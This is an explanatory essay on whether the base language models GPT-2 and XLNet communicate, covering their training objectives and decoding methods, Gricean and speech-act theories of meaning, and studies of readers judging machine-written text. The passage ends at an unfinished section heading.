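# Do GPT-2 and XLNet communicate? Fluent text, communicative intent and effects on readers

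## What are GPT-2 and XLNet, and what is denied of them?

GPT-2 and XLNet are language models from 2019. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words given other words, and can therefore also generate text. The AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February and released its largest version in November. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Google published XLNet in June. Both models learned by predicting parts of large collections of text, with no further training on instructions or people's judgements. Such models are called base models. GPT-2 in particular could produce paragraphs that read as if somebody had meant them. Critics of such systems say that the program does not understand its text, mean anything by it, or try to affect its readers. How far they are right depends in part on what the programs compute.

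### GPT-2: predicting the next token

A language model given the words "She poured herself a cup of" returns a number for every token in its vocabulary, a large one for "tea" and a tiny one for "Thursday". Tokens are common words and fragments that the program can combine into rarer words. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

To get from single tokens to whole texts, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, relied on a standard identity of probability theory. The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. For a text x with tokens x₁ to x_T:

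$$p(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

Training means running real text through the network and adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters θ, so that this product goes up. In practice one maximises its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

Suppose the text contains "New York". If the network gives "York" a probability of 0.01 after "New", that term of the sum is about −4.6. At a probability of 0.9, it is about −0.1. The adjustment pushes the term from −4.6 towards −0.1, and does the same for the terms of every other token in the dataset.

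The dataset was WebText, which the OpenAI team assembled by following links posted on the discussion site Reddit. They kept only links with at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of other users' approval. After removing duplicates and all Wikipedia pages, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text. They trained networks of four sizes on it, from 117 million parameters in 12 layers to 1,542 million in 48. They called only the largest GPT-2, but people now use the name for all four. Each can process up to 1,024 tokens at a time.

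To write text, the program computes the probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same opening can lead to different continuations. Top-k sampling is a compromise that draws only from the k most probable tokens. Radford and colleagues used greedy decoding for answers and translations, top-k sampling with k = 2 for summaries (this produced less repetition than greedy decoding) and k = 40 for the long passages they printed to showcase the model's writing.

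The Gettysburg Address occurs about 40 times in WebText. Given its first sentence and a half, GPT-2 reproduced the speech when it used greedy decoding. When it sampled from the full distribution, it began by copying the speech but drifted into other text in a similar style, typically within 100 to 200 tokens. Such copying was the exception. When GPT-2 continued articles it had not seen, over 30% of its continuations had no run of eight words in common with the training data, and most overlapped with that data less than the real continuations did. So copying does not explain whatever is missing from GPT-2's writing.

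### XLNet: predicting in random orders

A left-to-right model never uses the words that come after the one it is predicting. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, considered this a handicap for tasks such as answering questions about a passage. In their example, "Thom Yorke is the singer of Radiohead", a left-to-right network processes "Thom Yorke" before it reaches "Radiohead", so its internal representation of the singer's name cannot reflect the later word. BERT, a 2018 Google model, used the words on both sides. It learned by filling in blanked-out words, but it predicted them separately, as if they were unrelated.

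XLNet still predicts one token at a time, and shuffles the order in which it does so. A text of T tokens allows T! different orders. Write z for one of them and z_i for the position that comes i-th in it. The objective is then an average over all the orders, which is the same as the expected value for an order drawn at random:

$$\max_\theta\; \frac{1}{T!}\sum_{z}\;\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_{z_i}\mid x_{z_1},\ldots,x_{z_{i-1}})$$

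The sentence stays in its normal order. The network receives the position of each visible word and the position of the word it must predict. Without the position of the missing word, it would have to make the same prediction for two different gaps from the same visible words.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with the five words "New York is a city", which allow 5! = 120 orders. Say the draw comes out as: is, a, city, York, New. The inner sum, for that one order, is then

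$$\log p(\text{is})+\log p(\text{a}\mid\text{is})+\log p(\text{city}\mid\text{is, a})+\log p(\text{York}\mid\text{is, a, city})+\log p(\text{New}\mid\text{is, a, city, York})$$

GPT-2's objective uses only one order for the same sentence, so the model always predicts "York" from "New" alone and never uses "York" to predict "New". Under its own objective, XLNet predicts "York" from "New" alone in 6 of the 120 orders. In 24 orders "York" comes last and XLNet predicts it from all four other words, and in another 24 it comes first and XLNet predicts it from none. Across all the orders, the objective trains XLNet to predict each word from every possible subset of the others.

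Predicting words from very little context is difficult, and in early trials it slowed training. XLNet was therefore trained to predict only the tail of each order, about one token in six. If the tail here is the last two words, the objective keeps only its final two terms: "York" given the other three words, then "New" given those three and "York". BERT, given the same two blanks, would have to predict "New" without seeing "York".

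The largest XLNet has 24 layers and the same internal width as the second-smallest of OpenAI's four networks, so it is much smaller than the largest of them, GPT-2 itself. It was trained on more text than GPT-2, about 158 GB (32.89 billion word pieces) from Wikipedia, books, newswire and filtered web pages.

### An odd example of a writing machine

The full title of the XLNet paper ends in "for Language Understanding", and its tests fit that description. Yang and colleagues tested XLNet on answering exam questions about English passages, finding answers in encyclopedia articles, sorting film and restaurant reviews, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and ranking web pages for a search. XLNet beat BERT on 20 tasks, none of which required it to write anything. In *Assessing Discourse Relations in Language Generation from GPT-2*, Ko and Li (2020) remark that GPT-2 is the natural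 choice for writing text because its training follows the order in which people write.

XLNet can still write text. Its training objective includes left-to-right order, so it can repeatedly predict the next position, as GPT-2 does. Hugging Face, a company that maintains a popular library of language models, used this ability in a public demo called Write With Transformer, where visitors started a text and a model continued it. The demo's page listed XLNet directly below GPT-2 and praised XLNet's "impressive generative coherence", but it gives no measurement to support this. *Exploring Transformers in Natural Language Generation* (Topal, Bas and van Heerden, 2021) also counts XLNet among three model families that matter for machine writing, but it prints output only from the other two, GPT and BERT. The evidence for fluent writing is therefore much better for GPT-2 than for XLNet, though both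 models learned to do the same kind of thing.

### No term for a reader

The training objectives of GPT-2 and XLNet contain tokens, parameters and, for XLNet, the order in which tokens are predicted. Neither has a term for a reader, or for what a reader believes before reading the output or does afterwards. During training, the network scores text that already exists, so there is no output to read yet.

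Readers came closest to having a role in training through the selection of GPT-2's data. Radford and colleagues included pages whose links had received at least three karma on Reddit, which they treated as a rough sign that other users had found the link interesting, educational or funny. But those reactions applied to whole pages that people had shared, and the scores weren't used after the pages were selected. For readers to count in training itself, the objective would need something like a score for how people judged each text the model produced, which reward training supplies.

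The AI assistants of 2026 begin as base models much like these, but their developers then give them post-training, which is further training on instructions, on human judgements and on whether the model completed a task. They also hold conversations and carry out work with software tools, whereas GPT-2 and XLNet, as released, could only generate more text.

The fact that the training objective has no reader in it does not prove that the trained model has none. GPT-2's objective has no term for summarising either, yet when Radford and colleagues put "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article, the model produced something like a summary. Without that hint, its score against human summaries fell by 6.4 points. The summaries were poor, scoring barely better than three sentences taken at random from the article, but the hint plainly changed what the model was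 doing. Radford and colleagues guessed that because people on the web write "TL;DR" and then summarise, a network that has to predict what comes next does better if it picks up the task.

A training objective determines which outputs score well, but not how the network arrives at them. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, applies this point to intentions. The documents in a training set come from people who wanted something. For example, the next sentence of a letter of complaint is easier to predict for a system that has inferred that the writer is angry and wants a refund. Andreas argues that language models do infer such properties of a likely author, and that these inferences then steer the text they generate much as an author's own intentions would.

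Even if that is right, the model could infer who is writing without representing who will read. A network can also encode an intention without that intention governing what it does. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports this second gap in much later models that were interpreting messages. All six models tested encoded what the sender wanted, but three still answered the literal words. So the formulas establish that nobody trained GPT-2 or XLNet to affect readers, but experiments are needed to find out what the networks came to represent.

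### Three denials

The critics' claim runs together three things that are worth pulling apart.

1. The model does not understand the meaning of what it writes.
2. It has no communicative intent: there is nothing it is trying to get across.
3. It does not aim at any effect on a reader.

In people, understanding a language, having something to communicate and writing for an effect on a reader usually occur together, so it is easy to confuse them, but they don't always. Someone who tries out a new pen by writing "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" understands the sentence but has nothing to tell anyone. A traveller in Budapest who reads a line of Hungarian from a phrasebook to ask for the station wants to communicate something, but could not say which of the words means "station". A bored pupil who copies out a page of Latin so that the teacher will think the pupil is working is writing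 for an effect on a reader, but has no message in Latin and may not know a word of it.

The three also call for different evidence. The dispute over understanding is largely about whether text alone can teach meaning. Critics argue that it cannot, using a thought experiment about an octopus listening in on a telegraph cable. What counts as communicative intent is first a philosophical question, and most of the discussion goes back to the British philosopher Paul Grice, who analysed meaning something in terms of what a speaker intends an audience to recognise. The training objectives bear most directly on the denial about effects. GPT-2's text does affect readers, who have laughed at it and taken it for human work. The claim is only that the program did not aim to produce these effects.

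The best-known statement of this position is Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues' *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique of the race towards ever larger language models. They describe such a model as stitching together linguistic forms according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. They write that its text is not based on communicative intent, a model of the world or a "model of the reader's state of mind", because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

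That reason accurately describes how GPT-2 and XLNet were trained. But the conclusion about the reader's state of mind goes further, because it concerns what is inside the finished network, and the TL;DR case shows how unsafe it is to infer that from the training. A system could also have some model of readers without any wish to influence them, just as a person can know exactly what would annoy a neighbour and have no plans to do it.

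A year earlier, a doctoral thesis had made a related complaint about GPT-2. Kang (2020), in *Linguistically Informed Language Generation*, gave the model the opening "Every natural text is written in some style" and compared the result with a human paragraph that began with the same sentence. Kang found a specific intent in the human paragraph, to convey how complicated style is, but thought GPT-2's made sense only on the surface. GPT-2's paragraph raised a problem about style, proposed finding a suitable dictionary, and ended by defining a text as a collage of words and sounds. Two automatic measures of coherence nevertheless scored it higher than the human paragraph. One of them rewards predictable wording and used a related GPT model to do the scoring, which makes its result less surprising. The comparison is only suggestive because it rests on a single pair of texts. The human paragraph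 also appears later in the thesis in nearly the same words, so Kang hardly had to infer its intent from the text.

In *Plan ahead*, Kang and Hovy (2020) argued that people decide what to say before they decide how to say it, whereas a model that predicts word by word has no separate step for deciding what to say. Their system added this step by predicting a few keywords for a missing sentence and then steering GPT-2 or BERT towards using them. Human judges preferred its paragraphs to those of the baseline systems. Kang and Hovy call the keywords an approximation of the generator's "topical intents", and the term fits insofar as the program settles on a subject before it writes. But the system predicts the keywords from the surrounding sentences alone, and training rewards keywords that match what the original author wrote, so this kind of intent still involves no reader.

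## What must a writer intend in order to communicate?

A program can choose a subject by picking keywords before it writes, without intending to get any response from a reader. Paul Grice argued that meaning something by an utterance requires intending to get a response from an audience, but that this intention alone is not enough.

### Grice's three clauses

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, asked what distinguishes two uses of the word "mean". "Those spots mean measles" reports a connection in nature. Nobody means anything by the spots, and the statement is wrong if the patient doesn't have measles. In "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full", the conductor meant something by ringing, and may have meant it even if the bus has empty seats, because the conductor could be mistaken.

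Grice explained meaning by what a particular person intends on a particular occasion, rather than by what a sign tends to make people believe. A reliable effect on an audience is not enough for meaning. In his example, people who see a man putting on a tail coat tend to conclude that he is going to a dance, but putting on a coat is not a way of telling anyone so.

Say Nina leaves a note on the kitchen table for her flatmate Omar: "The milk is off." On Grice's analysis, she means by it that the milk is off if she writes it intending that

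1. Omar comes to believe that the milk is off;
2. Omar recognises that she intends him to believe this;
3. his recognising her intention is at least part of his reason for believing it.

Omar has not smelled the milk. He believes the note because Nina evidently wants him to, and he can't think why she would want that if the milk were fine. If the note were a request, Nina would want an action instead of a belief, but the other two clauses would stay the same.

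Grice showed that intending to produce a belief in someone is not enough. Suppose I leave somebody's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. I intend to produce a belief, but I have not told the detective anything, and my plan depends on the detective never finding out what I intended. Grice's analysis therefore also requires the speaker to intend that the audience recognize the intention.

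Even that is not enough, as Grice showed with Herod, who presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a charger. Herod intends her to believe that John is dead, and no doubt intends her to recognize that intention. Grice still denied that Herod meant, by presenting the head, that John was dead. Herod let her know it without telling her, because she didn't need to recognize his intention to be convinced. She would have believed it if she had found the head by accident. Grice made the same point with a jealous husband. A photograph of his wife with another man will make him suspicious even if somebody leaves it in his room by accident, but a drawing of the same scene will do so only if he thinks the person who drew it was trying to tell him something and wasn't just doodling. Nina's note is like the drawing, whereas leaving the open carton where Omar would see it would have been like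 the photograph.

Grice added two restrictions. First, the audience's recognition must be a reason for the response, not merely a cause of it. If someone automatically blushed whenever they recognised that I had grunted to make them blush, my grunt would still not mean anything. Second, only the immediate response counts. Nina may hope that Omar will buy more milk, but he would do so because the milk is off, whether or not he noticed her hope, so the hope is not part of what she meant.

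None of this commits Grice to saying that people rehearse the clauses before they speak. He said he did not want to fill our talking life with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". We infer what speakers intend from the circumstances and their obvious purposes, much as we infer why a man is running away from a bull. If someone calls for a pump at a fire, for example, we can tell that they don't want a bicycle pump.

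Grice's analysis connects two of the denials about language models. If Grice is right, a communicative intention requires aiming at some effect on an audience, so a program with no such aim would mean nothing by its text. Having that aim is not enough, though, because Herod and the person with the handkerchief both aim at an effect and neither means anything by what they do.

### Saying, doing in saying, and bringing about

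Grice's Oxford colleague J. L. Austin distinguished three kinds of act in *How To Do Things with Words*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012) describes these distinctions as nearly canonical. A locutionary act is saying something, which means producing words with a certain sense and reference. An illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying it, such as warning, asking or promising. A perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying it, such as persuading, deterring or annoying someone. In Austin's example, a man says "Shoot her!" In saying it he orders me to shoot her, and by saying it he may persuade me to. When Nina says the milk is off, her locutionary act is saying so, her illocutionary act is warning Omar, and her perlocutionary act is stopping him from pouring it into his coffee.

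A rough test separates a warning from its results. Nina can warn Omar by saying "I warn you that the milk is off", but she can't convince him by saying "I convince you that the milk is off". *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts* (Strawson, 1964) explains that speakers can announce what they intend because they have authority over it, whereas the outcome is not only up to them.

A warning does depend on its audience in one respect. The audience has to understand the words and take them as a warning, which Austin called uptake. If Omar thinks Nina's note is a joke, she has only tried to warn him. If he takes it as a warning but drinks the milk anyway, she has still warned him, though she hasn't deterred him.

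People can also produce perlocutionary effects that they never wanted. Austin distinguished the object of such an act from a mere sequel. If someone tries to warn a person and only alarms them, the alarm is a sequel. An "intended impact on readers" is an object in this sense, and it requires only the first of Grice's three clauses.

A bored pupil who copies out Latin to look busy is writing for an effect that depends on hiding the intention, since the plan fails if the teacher recognises it. The pupil may not even perform a complete locution, because Austin held that a person who reads out a Latin sentence without knowing the words has uttered them but has not used them with a sense and reference. Strawson discussed showing off, which also depends on hiding the intention, though the speaker usually understands the words. People who show off talk for effect, and an audience that notices may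 well feel disgust instead of the admiration they hoped for.

Strawson used Grice's analysis to explain illocutionary acts like warning, in which the speaker wants the audience to recognize what the speaker is trying to do. But he did not think the analysis covered all illocutionary acts. A bridge player who lets slip the word "redouble" at the right point in a strict game has redoubled, whatever the player intended. The rules of bridge play the role here that intentions play in Nina's note. Followers of Grice usually reply that such acts belong to the study of institutions, not communication. That seems to shrink the subject to fit the theory, since the other players surely learn something from the bid.

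### Diaries, reminders and announcements

Grice's account works best when the speaker supplies information the listener lacks, as Nina does for Omar. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* gives several cases that fit it less well. If I say "Her name is Rose" to a friend who is trying to remember the name, I am not trying to give the friend a new belief. A student who answers that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815 does not expect to tell the examiner anything new. Both speakers plainly mean something, although their audiences already believed it.

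In 1969 Grice dealt with these cases by redescribing the intended response. Someone who reminds a friend of something intends to produce an activated belief, one that the friend has in mind at that moment. The student taking the exam intends the examiner to actively believe that the student believes the battle was in 1815. Both changes are reasonable, because people ordinarily want these results from reminders and exam answers.

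Diaries and soliloquies are harder cases, since they may have no audience. Grice appealed to a future or merely possible audience. That fits a diarist who writes for a later self, or someone practising a speech in an empty room, but not a man who mutters "I've been a fool" on a deserted beach and would be mortified if anyone heard him. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer, who developed Grice's theory, treated cases that resist the analysis as meaning in an extended sense, which depends on the ordinary one. Another philosopher, William Alston, was not persuaded that this could explain all of them.

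A railway employee may announce that the next London train departs at 4 pm without caring whether anyone believes it. Passengers learn the time of their train, and it would be odd to deny that the employee communicated it. If so, people can communicate without aiming at any effect, which contradicts Grice's account. A defender of Grice could answer that the railway company wants passengers to believe the announcement, and that the employee is passing on the company's message. This seems the best answer, but it attributes the relevant intention to the company rather than to the person who produces the words.

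Reminders are also a problem for Grice's third clause. If I hold up a rose to remind my friend of the name, the flower may bring it to mind before my friend thinks about what I intend. Partly for this reason, several philosophers who otherwise follow Grice have weakened or dropped the third clause. Without it, Herod counts as telling Salome that John is dead. That is not obviously a bad result, because intuitions about Herod and the photograph are less firm than Grice thought.

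### Hidden intentions

The objections so far suggest that Grice's conditions are too strict, but Strawson showed that they are also too weak in another respect. His abstract example can be set in Nina's kitchen. She has seen a mouse and wants Omar to believe that there are mice. She lays out crumbs and a gnawed packet, knowing that he is watching from the hall and that he thinks she hasn't noticed him. She intends him to see that the evidence is fake, but to reason that she wouldn't go to such lengths to make him believe in mice unless there really were some. Omar reasons just as she planned and comes to believe that there are mice.

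Her intentions satisfy all three clauses. She intends Omar to believe there are mice, intends him to recognise that intention, and intends that recognition to be his reason for the belief. But she has not told him anything, because as far as he knows, she didn't mean him to see what she was doing. Strawson therefore added a fourth clause, which requires the speaker to intend the audience to recognise that she wants her first intention to be recognised.

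Schiffer constructed further cases and concluded that four clauses were not enough either, because someone can always invent a case in which the speaker hides the last intention on the list. He proposed that communicators try to create mutual knowledge, meaning that both parties know what the speaker intends, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Grice preferred to forbid such hidden intentions.

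Some critics find this ban arbitrary because it rules out Nina's trick with the crumbs but allows ordinary lying. One reason to treat the two differently is that liars are open about wanting you to believe what they say and hide only that they don't believe it themselves, while Nina hides part of the intention by which she hopes to convince Omar. Her trick lacks what Strawson called overtness. Insinuating lacks it too, which is why he did not count it as an illocutionary act. People who insinuate want the audience to suspect what they are after, but never so clearly that they would have to admit it.

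### Children, apes and layered thoughts

In the note about the milk, Nina intends Omar to recognise that she intends him to believe something. Small children communicate, but it is far from clear that they have thoughts with this many layers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that infants communicate flexibly soon after their first birthday, but that in the classic experiments children do not grasp that somebody can have a false belief until they are between three and a half and four. It also reports that deaf children who encounter words for mental states late, because their parents are hearing, are late in learning to reason about other minds and improve once they learn the words. This suggests that language helps children to think about minds, whereas Grice's account seems to require that they think about minds first.

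One response is that infants understand more than those tests reveal. *Twelve-Month-Olds' Understanding of Intention Transfer through Communication* describes an experiment by Martin, Onishi and Vouloumanos in which infants watched a woman repeatedly reach for one of two objects. When she could no longer reach either, she spoke a nonsense word to another person who could. The infants looked longer when this person took the other object, as if they had expected the word to convey the woman's preference. Coughs and emotional sounds did not have this effect. So twelve-month-olds seem to expect speech to convey what a speaker wants. The experiment doesn't settle whether they also think that the speaker wants this to be recognised.

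Grice defended his analysis by saying that he was explaining why communication is rational, not describing what goes through people's heads. Bart Geurts and Paula Rubio-Fernandez make this point with a distinction from the study of vision, between a task and the method used to carry it out. Two calculators may both double a number, one by adding it to itself and the other by multiplying it by two, and the same description of the task fits both. On this view, Grice's analysis describes the task of communicating. But if its clauses describe only the task, it is harder to use them to deny that a system communicates on the ground that its internal processes are of the wrong sort.

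### Weaker accounts

Others have lowered the requirements. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory replaces mutual knowledge with manifestness, which is less demanding. An assumption is manifest to a person who is able to represent it and take it to be true, even if she never does. On their account, a person communicates by doing something that makes it manifest to both her and her audience that she intends to make certain assumptions manifest to the audience. Someone who is asked how she feels and takes a bottle of aspirin out of her handbag has done this. The audience works out which assumptions she had in mind by looking for an interpretation that is worth the effort of finding it. Sperber and Wilson drop Grice's third clause and see a continuum from showing to telling. But they still think that understanding people requires reading their minds, so relevance theory on its own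 only partly answers the worry about infants.

Ruth Millikan's account does not require this mind-reading in most cases. She defines the proper function of a word or grammatical form as whatever explains why people keep reproducing it. Speakers keep using the imperative because hearers comply often enough to make it worthwhile, and the indicative's function is to produce true beliefs. When Omar reads "The milk is off", he normally just believes it, without thinking about Nina's intentions. People reason as Grice described only when this automatic process breaks down or someone exploits it. Grice's tail coat example is no obvious objection to Millikan, because men don't keep wearing tail coats in order to make onlookers conclude that they are going to a dance. Her argument that the process is automatic is weaker, because a process can feel automatic and still involve unconscious inference,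 a possibility she later granted.

Moore, in *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development*, simplifies Grice's account but keeps its basic structure. Moore requires that the speaker intends a response, intends the audience to recognise this, and does not intend to deceive the audience about either intention. The response need not be a belief. A speaker with no concept of belief can intend somebody to look at something or to stop touching them. Moore's account still distinguishes affecting people from communicating with them. If I secretly salt your food to make you drink, I have an aim but communicate nothing. To communicate, I would have to make you aware that I want you to drink.

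Getting someone's attention in this way may not take much sophistication. *The origin of great ape gestural forms* describes communicators who address their gestures to an audience, for example by making eye contact, and so prompt the audience to work out what they want. Moore thinks some apes may be capable of this, and cites orang-utans and bonobos that pointed to show an experimenter where to find a hidden tool. But according to *Inferential Communication*, nobody has yet shown conclusively that great apes intend to make their intentions manifest in the full mentalistic sense. An awkward question for anyone who thinks they do, listed in *Meaning in great ape communication*, is why apes don't point things out to one another in the wild.

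### From having an effect to wanting it recognised

These accounts differ mainly in how much they require of the communicator. Researchers who study animals use a similar scale, and *Investigating intentionality in elephant gestural communication* illustrates it with hot coals. Someone who yelps after picking up a hot coal has no goal in yelping. Someone who signals a companion to stop walking towards the coals wants to change what the companion does, and someone who signals that the coals are still hot wants to change what the companion knows.

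The table below uses a single row for attempts to change what readers believe or do, because a writer can try to influence readers' actions without thinking about their beliefs. It also includes selection, which matters to Millikan, and recognition, which matters to Grice. The rows run from the least to the most demanding condition, but a text can meet one condition without meeting those above it. For example, a letter lost in the post has no effect on its intended reader, even though its writer wanted it to.

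| Condition | Example | What a system would need |
|---|---|---|
| Has an effect | A passenger runs for a train after an announcement by an employee who does not care whether anyone believes it | An audience that reacts to its output. Nothing about the inside of the system matters. |
| Was selected for an effect | The imperative, which on Millikan's account persists because hearers often comply | A history in which the effects of earlier outputs on an audience helped to determine which ways of producing output survived. The system need not represent the audience. |
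| Represents the effect as a goal (Grice's first clause) | The pupil who copies out Latin to look busy | A representation of the response it is after, some means of predicting which output will produce that response, and a choice of output that depends on the prediction. |
| Wants the goal recognised (Grice's first two clauses) | Nina's note about the milk | A goal concerning the audience, a representation of the audience as able to work out that goal, and a choice of output that depends on making the goal clear. To meet Grice's third clause as well, the system must also intend this recognition to be part of the audience's reason for responding. |

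## Why did GPT-2's text seem meant to its readers?

GPT-2 affected readers from the day OpenAI announced it, 14 February 2019. One widely circulated sample was a news story about unicorns. A person wrote the first two sentences, in which a scientist finds a herd of unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes and learns that they speak perfect English. GPT-2 wrote the rest, which names the animals "Ovid's Unicorn", introduces Dr. Jorge Pérez, an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz, follows him and his companions up a mountain, and quotes him on how the herd's English might relate to evolution.

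Radford and colleagues picked this story from ten attempts. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that it took a few tries to get a good sample. About half the samples were reasonable on topics common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the model could do badly on technical or obscure topics. The team had also seen it repeat itself, change the subject abruptly and describe fires burning under water.

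### Skimming and reading

Sarah Constantin (2019), in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, reported that OpenAI's samples all looked normal when she skimmed them. The unicorn story has the usual parts of a press release about a discovery, including a remote place, a named expert with a university, quotations, and a cautious passage on what is still unknown. When she read it carefully, it stopped making sense. The unicorns are named after Ovid because of their horns, but Ovid was a Roman poet with no connection to horns. Each unicorn has four horns. In the story, unicorns may have originated when a human met a unicorn, although that means a unicorn already existed. Constantin doesn't mention another inconsistency, which is that the animals are new to science, yet finding them solves a mystery almost two centuries old.

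She noticed more when the subject interested her. She read a sample about Spanish history with interest and found it absurd. In it, Saladin's conquest of Jerusalem helps to drive the Muslims out of Spain. Video games don't interest her, so she paid little attention to a sample that continued a description of Pac-Man, and it seemed unobjectionable. Anyone who had played the game would have wondered about the ghosts' projectiles and the yellow ghost hiding in a safe house.

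Constantin concluded that GPT-2 could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, "against humans on autopilot". She also knew people who found nothing odd in the samples even when looking for flaws, though this is anecdotal and she doesn't say how many. Some replies to her essay suggest how readers could miss the flaws. One reader proposed that people repair contradictions without noticing, much as they overlook a doubled "the". Another had taken some of the nonsense for sloppy writing, and so had already assumed there was a writer.

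### Loops and gibberish

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave the second-largest GPT-2 the same unicorn opening and varied only how tokens were picked. Beam search, which keeps several partial continuations at a time and looks for the one with the highest overall probability, produced text about a study by researchers from the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, then repeated the university's name over and over. Sampling from the full distribution produced text about talking cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros", whose remarks include "Lunch, marge".

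Beam search gets stuck in a loop because it looks for probable text, and each repetition of a phrase makes the next more probable. Full sampling, by contrast, occasionally picks an odd word, because the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely at a given point but together have a significant probability. The program must then continue from that word.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which cuts off the unlikely tokens at a point that depends on the context. The program keeps the smallest set of tokens V whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value p:

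$$\sum_{x\in V} P(x\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1}) \ge p$$

The program then rescales those probabilities so that they sum to 1, and draws a token at random according to them. Suppose that after "She poured herself a cup of" the model gives "tea" 0.6, "coffee" 0.3 and "water" 0.06. With p = 0.95, the program keeps only these three. After "My favourite word is", it might have to keep hundreds. Top-k sampling with k = 40 would keep 40 tokens in both cases, too many for the first and too few for the second.

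The table gives some of their results for passages of up to 200 tokens. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model. A perplexity of 12 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

| Source of the text | Passages that ended in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
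| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Full sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |

In *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?*, See, Pappu and colleagues (2019) also attributed repetition to the decoding method rather than to the model or a shortage of training data. They trained the smallest GPT-2 further on stories that Reddit users had written in response to prompts, then had it generate new ones by choosing each token from the k most likely. They generated 1,000 stories of 150 words at each of several values of k, from 1 up to the whole vocabulary. At k = 2, one narrator says "I've always been a strong man" twice in a row. As k approached the size of the vocabulary, the stories came to match human ones in repetition, sentence length and the mix of parts of speech. A specialised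 story generator trained on a forty-fifth as much data was almost as repetitive as GPT-2 at the same k.

Loops and gibberish are failures of fluency, but one of these findings touches on intent. GPT-2 assigns much lower probabilities to human writing than to the text that beam search produces, and Holtzman and colleagues doubt that larger models trained in the same way would change this. They cite Grice, who argued in his later work on conversation that people avoid stating the obvious. Nina's note about the milk is worth writing because Omar doesn't expect the milk to be off. A program that always searches for the most probable words will tend to produce what a reader expects.

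This conjecture about why people write as they do is plausible, but it doesn't provide a test for intent. Nucleus sampling brings the perplexity back to nearly the human level by drawing tokens at random, which involves no attempt to tell anyone anything new.

### Clauses that do not fit together

Better sampling does not prevent GPT-2 from writing things that make no sense, such as a unicorn with four horns. In one story that See and colleagues generated at k = 1,000, a plane sits idle "at 3:26 PM on a Thursday night". They thought it clear from reading such stories that they lacked common sense, knowledge of the world and coherence between sentences. They did not have human judges confirm this, and they tested only the smallest GPT-2 model.

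The same network was surprisingly good at recognising a sensible sentence order in stories written by people. See and colleagues took the first 15 sentences of each human story and made 14 altered versions, each with two neighbouring sentences swapped. GPT-2 rated at least one altered version above the original in only 2.17% of cases, compared with 93.33% expected from random guessing. So it had learned more about how a story should progress than its own stories showed.

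Ko and Li studied the connectives between clauses. In "Jazz is good, because my favorite is country music", for example, each half is fine on its own, but "because" is the wrong connective. In one test, they gave the second-smallest GPT-2 the first half of a sentence and a connective such as "because" or "but", and had it write the second half. They then hid the connective in 1,200 of the resulting sentences and asked five crowd workers per sentence how the two halves were related.

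When at least three workers agreed, their answer matched the connective 74.9% of the time. By Ko and Li's counts, the rate was about the same for "but" and similar words, but only about 60% for "because", "so" and "if". GPT-2 did best where the relation was obvious. The match was 92.6% when all five workers agreed and 53.2% when only three did. The overall figure rose to 81.5% after GPT-2 was further trained on small talk and chose its own connectives. Some of the mismatches are probably not errors, because two clauses can often be related in more than one way.

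To judge whether these failures of coherence are signs that nobody was trying to say anything, it helps to know what happens when they become harder to see.

### Current text

The evidence so far concerns models from 2019, and newer text gives readers far fewer clues to its origin. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI content from human content. Of 24 results on text, only two were clearly better than chance. This test was somewhat strict, because Ramos used the number of readers as the sample size. In one study, two people identified AI-written application statements 97% and 99% of the time, but the result did not count as clearly above chance because there were only two readers. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reported in December on another study, which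 suggests that people are not especially good at identifying AI-written fiction either.

Practice does help readers spot AI-generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five people who often wrote with AI caught 92.7% of AI-generated articles and mistook 3.3% of the human-written ones for AI. Four people who did not write with AI caught 56.7% and mistook 52.5% of the human-written ones, so they were more or less guessing. Newer text still has recognisable patterns, then, but most readers don't know them, and they are less obvious than errors like GPT-2's four-horned unicorn.

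Readers' expectations also affect whether text seems meant. In one small study that Ramos covers, people judged whether they had been chatting with an AI. Those the researchers had warned that they might be were right 85% of the time, and the others 52%. People seem to assume they are talking to a person unless something prompts them to question it.

### Readers supply an author

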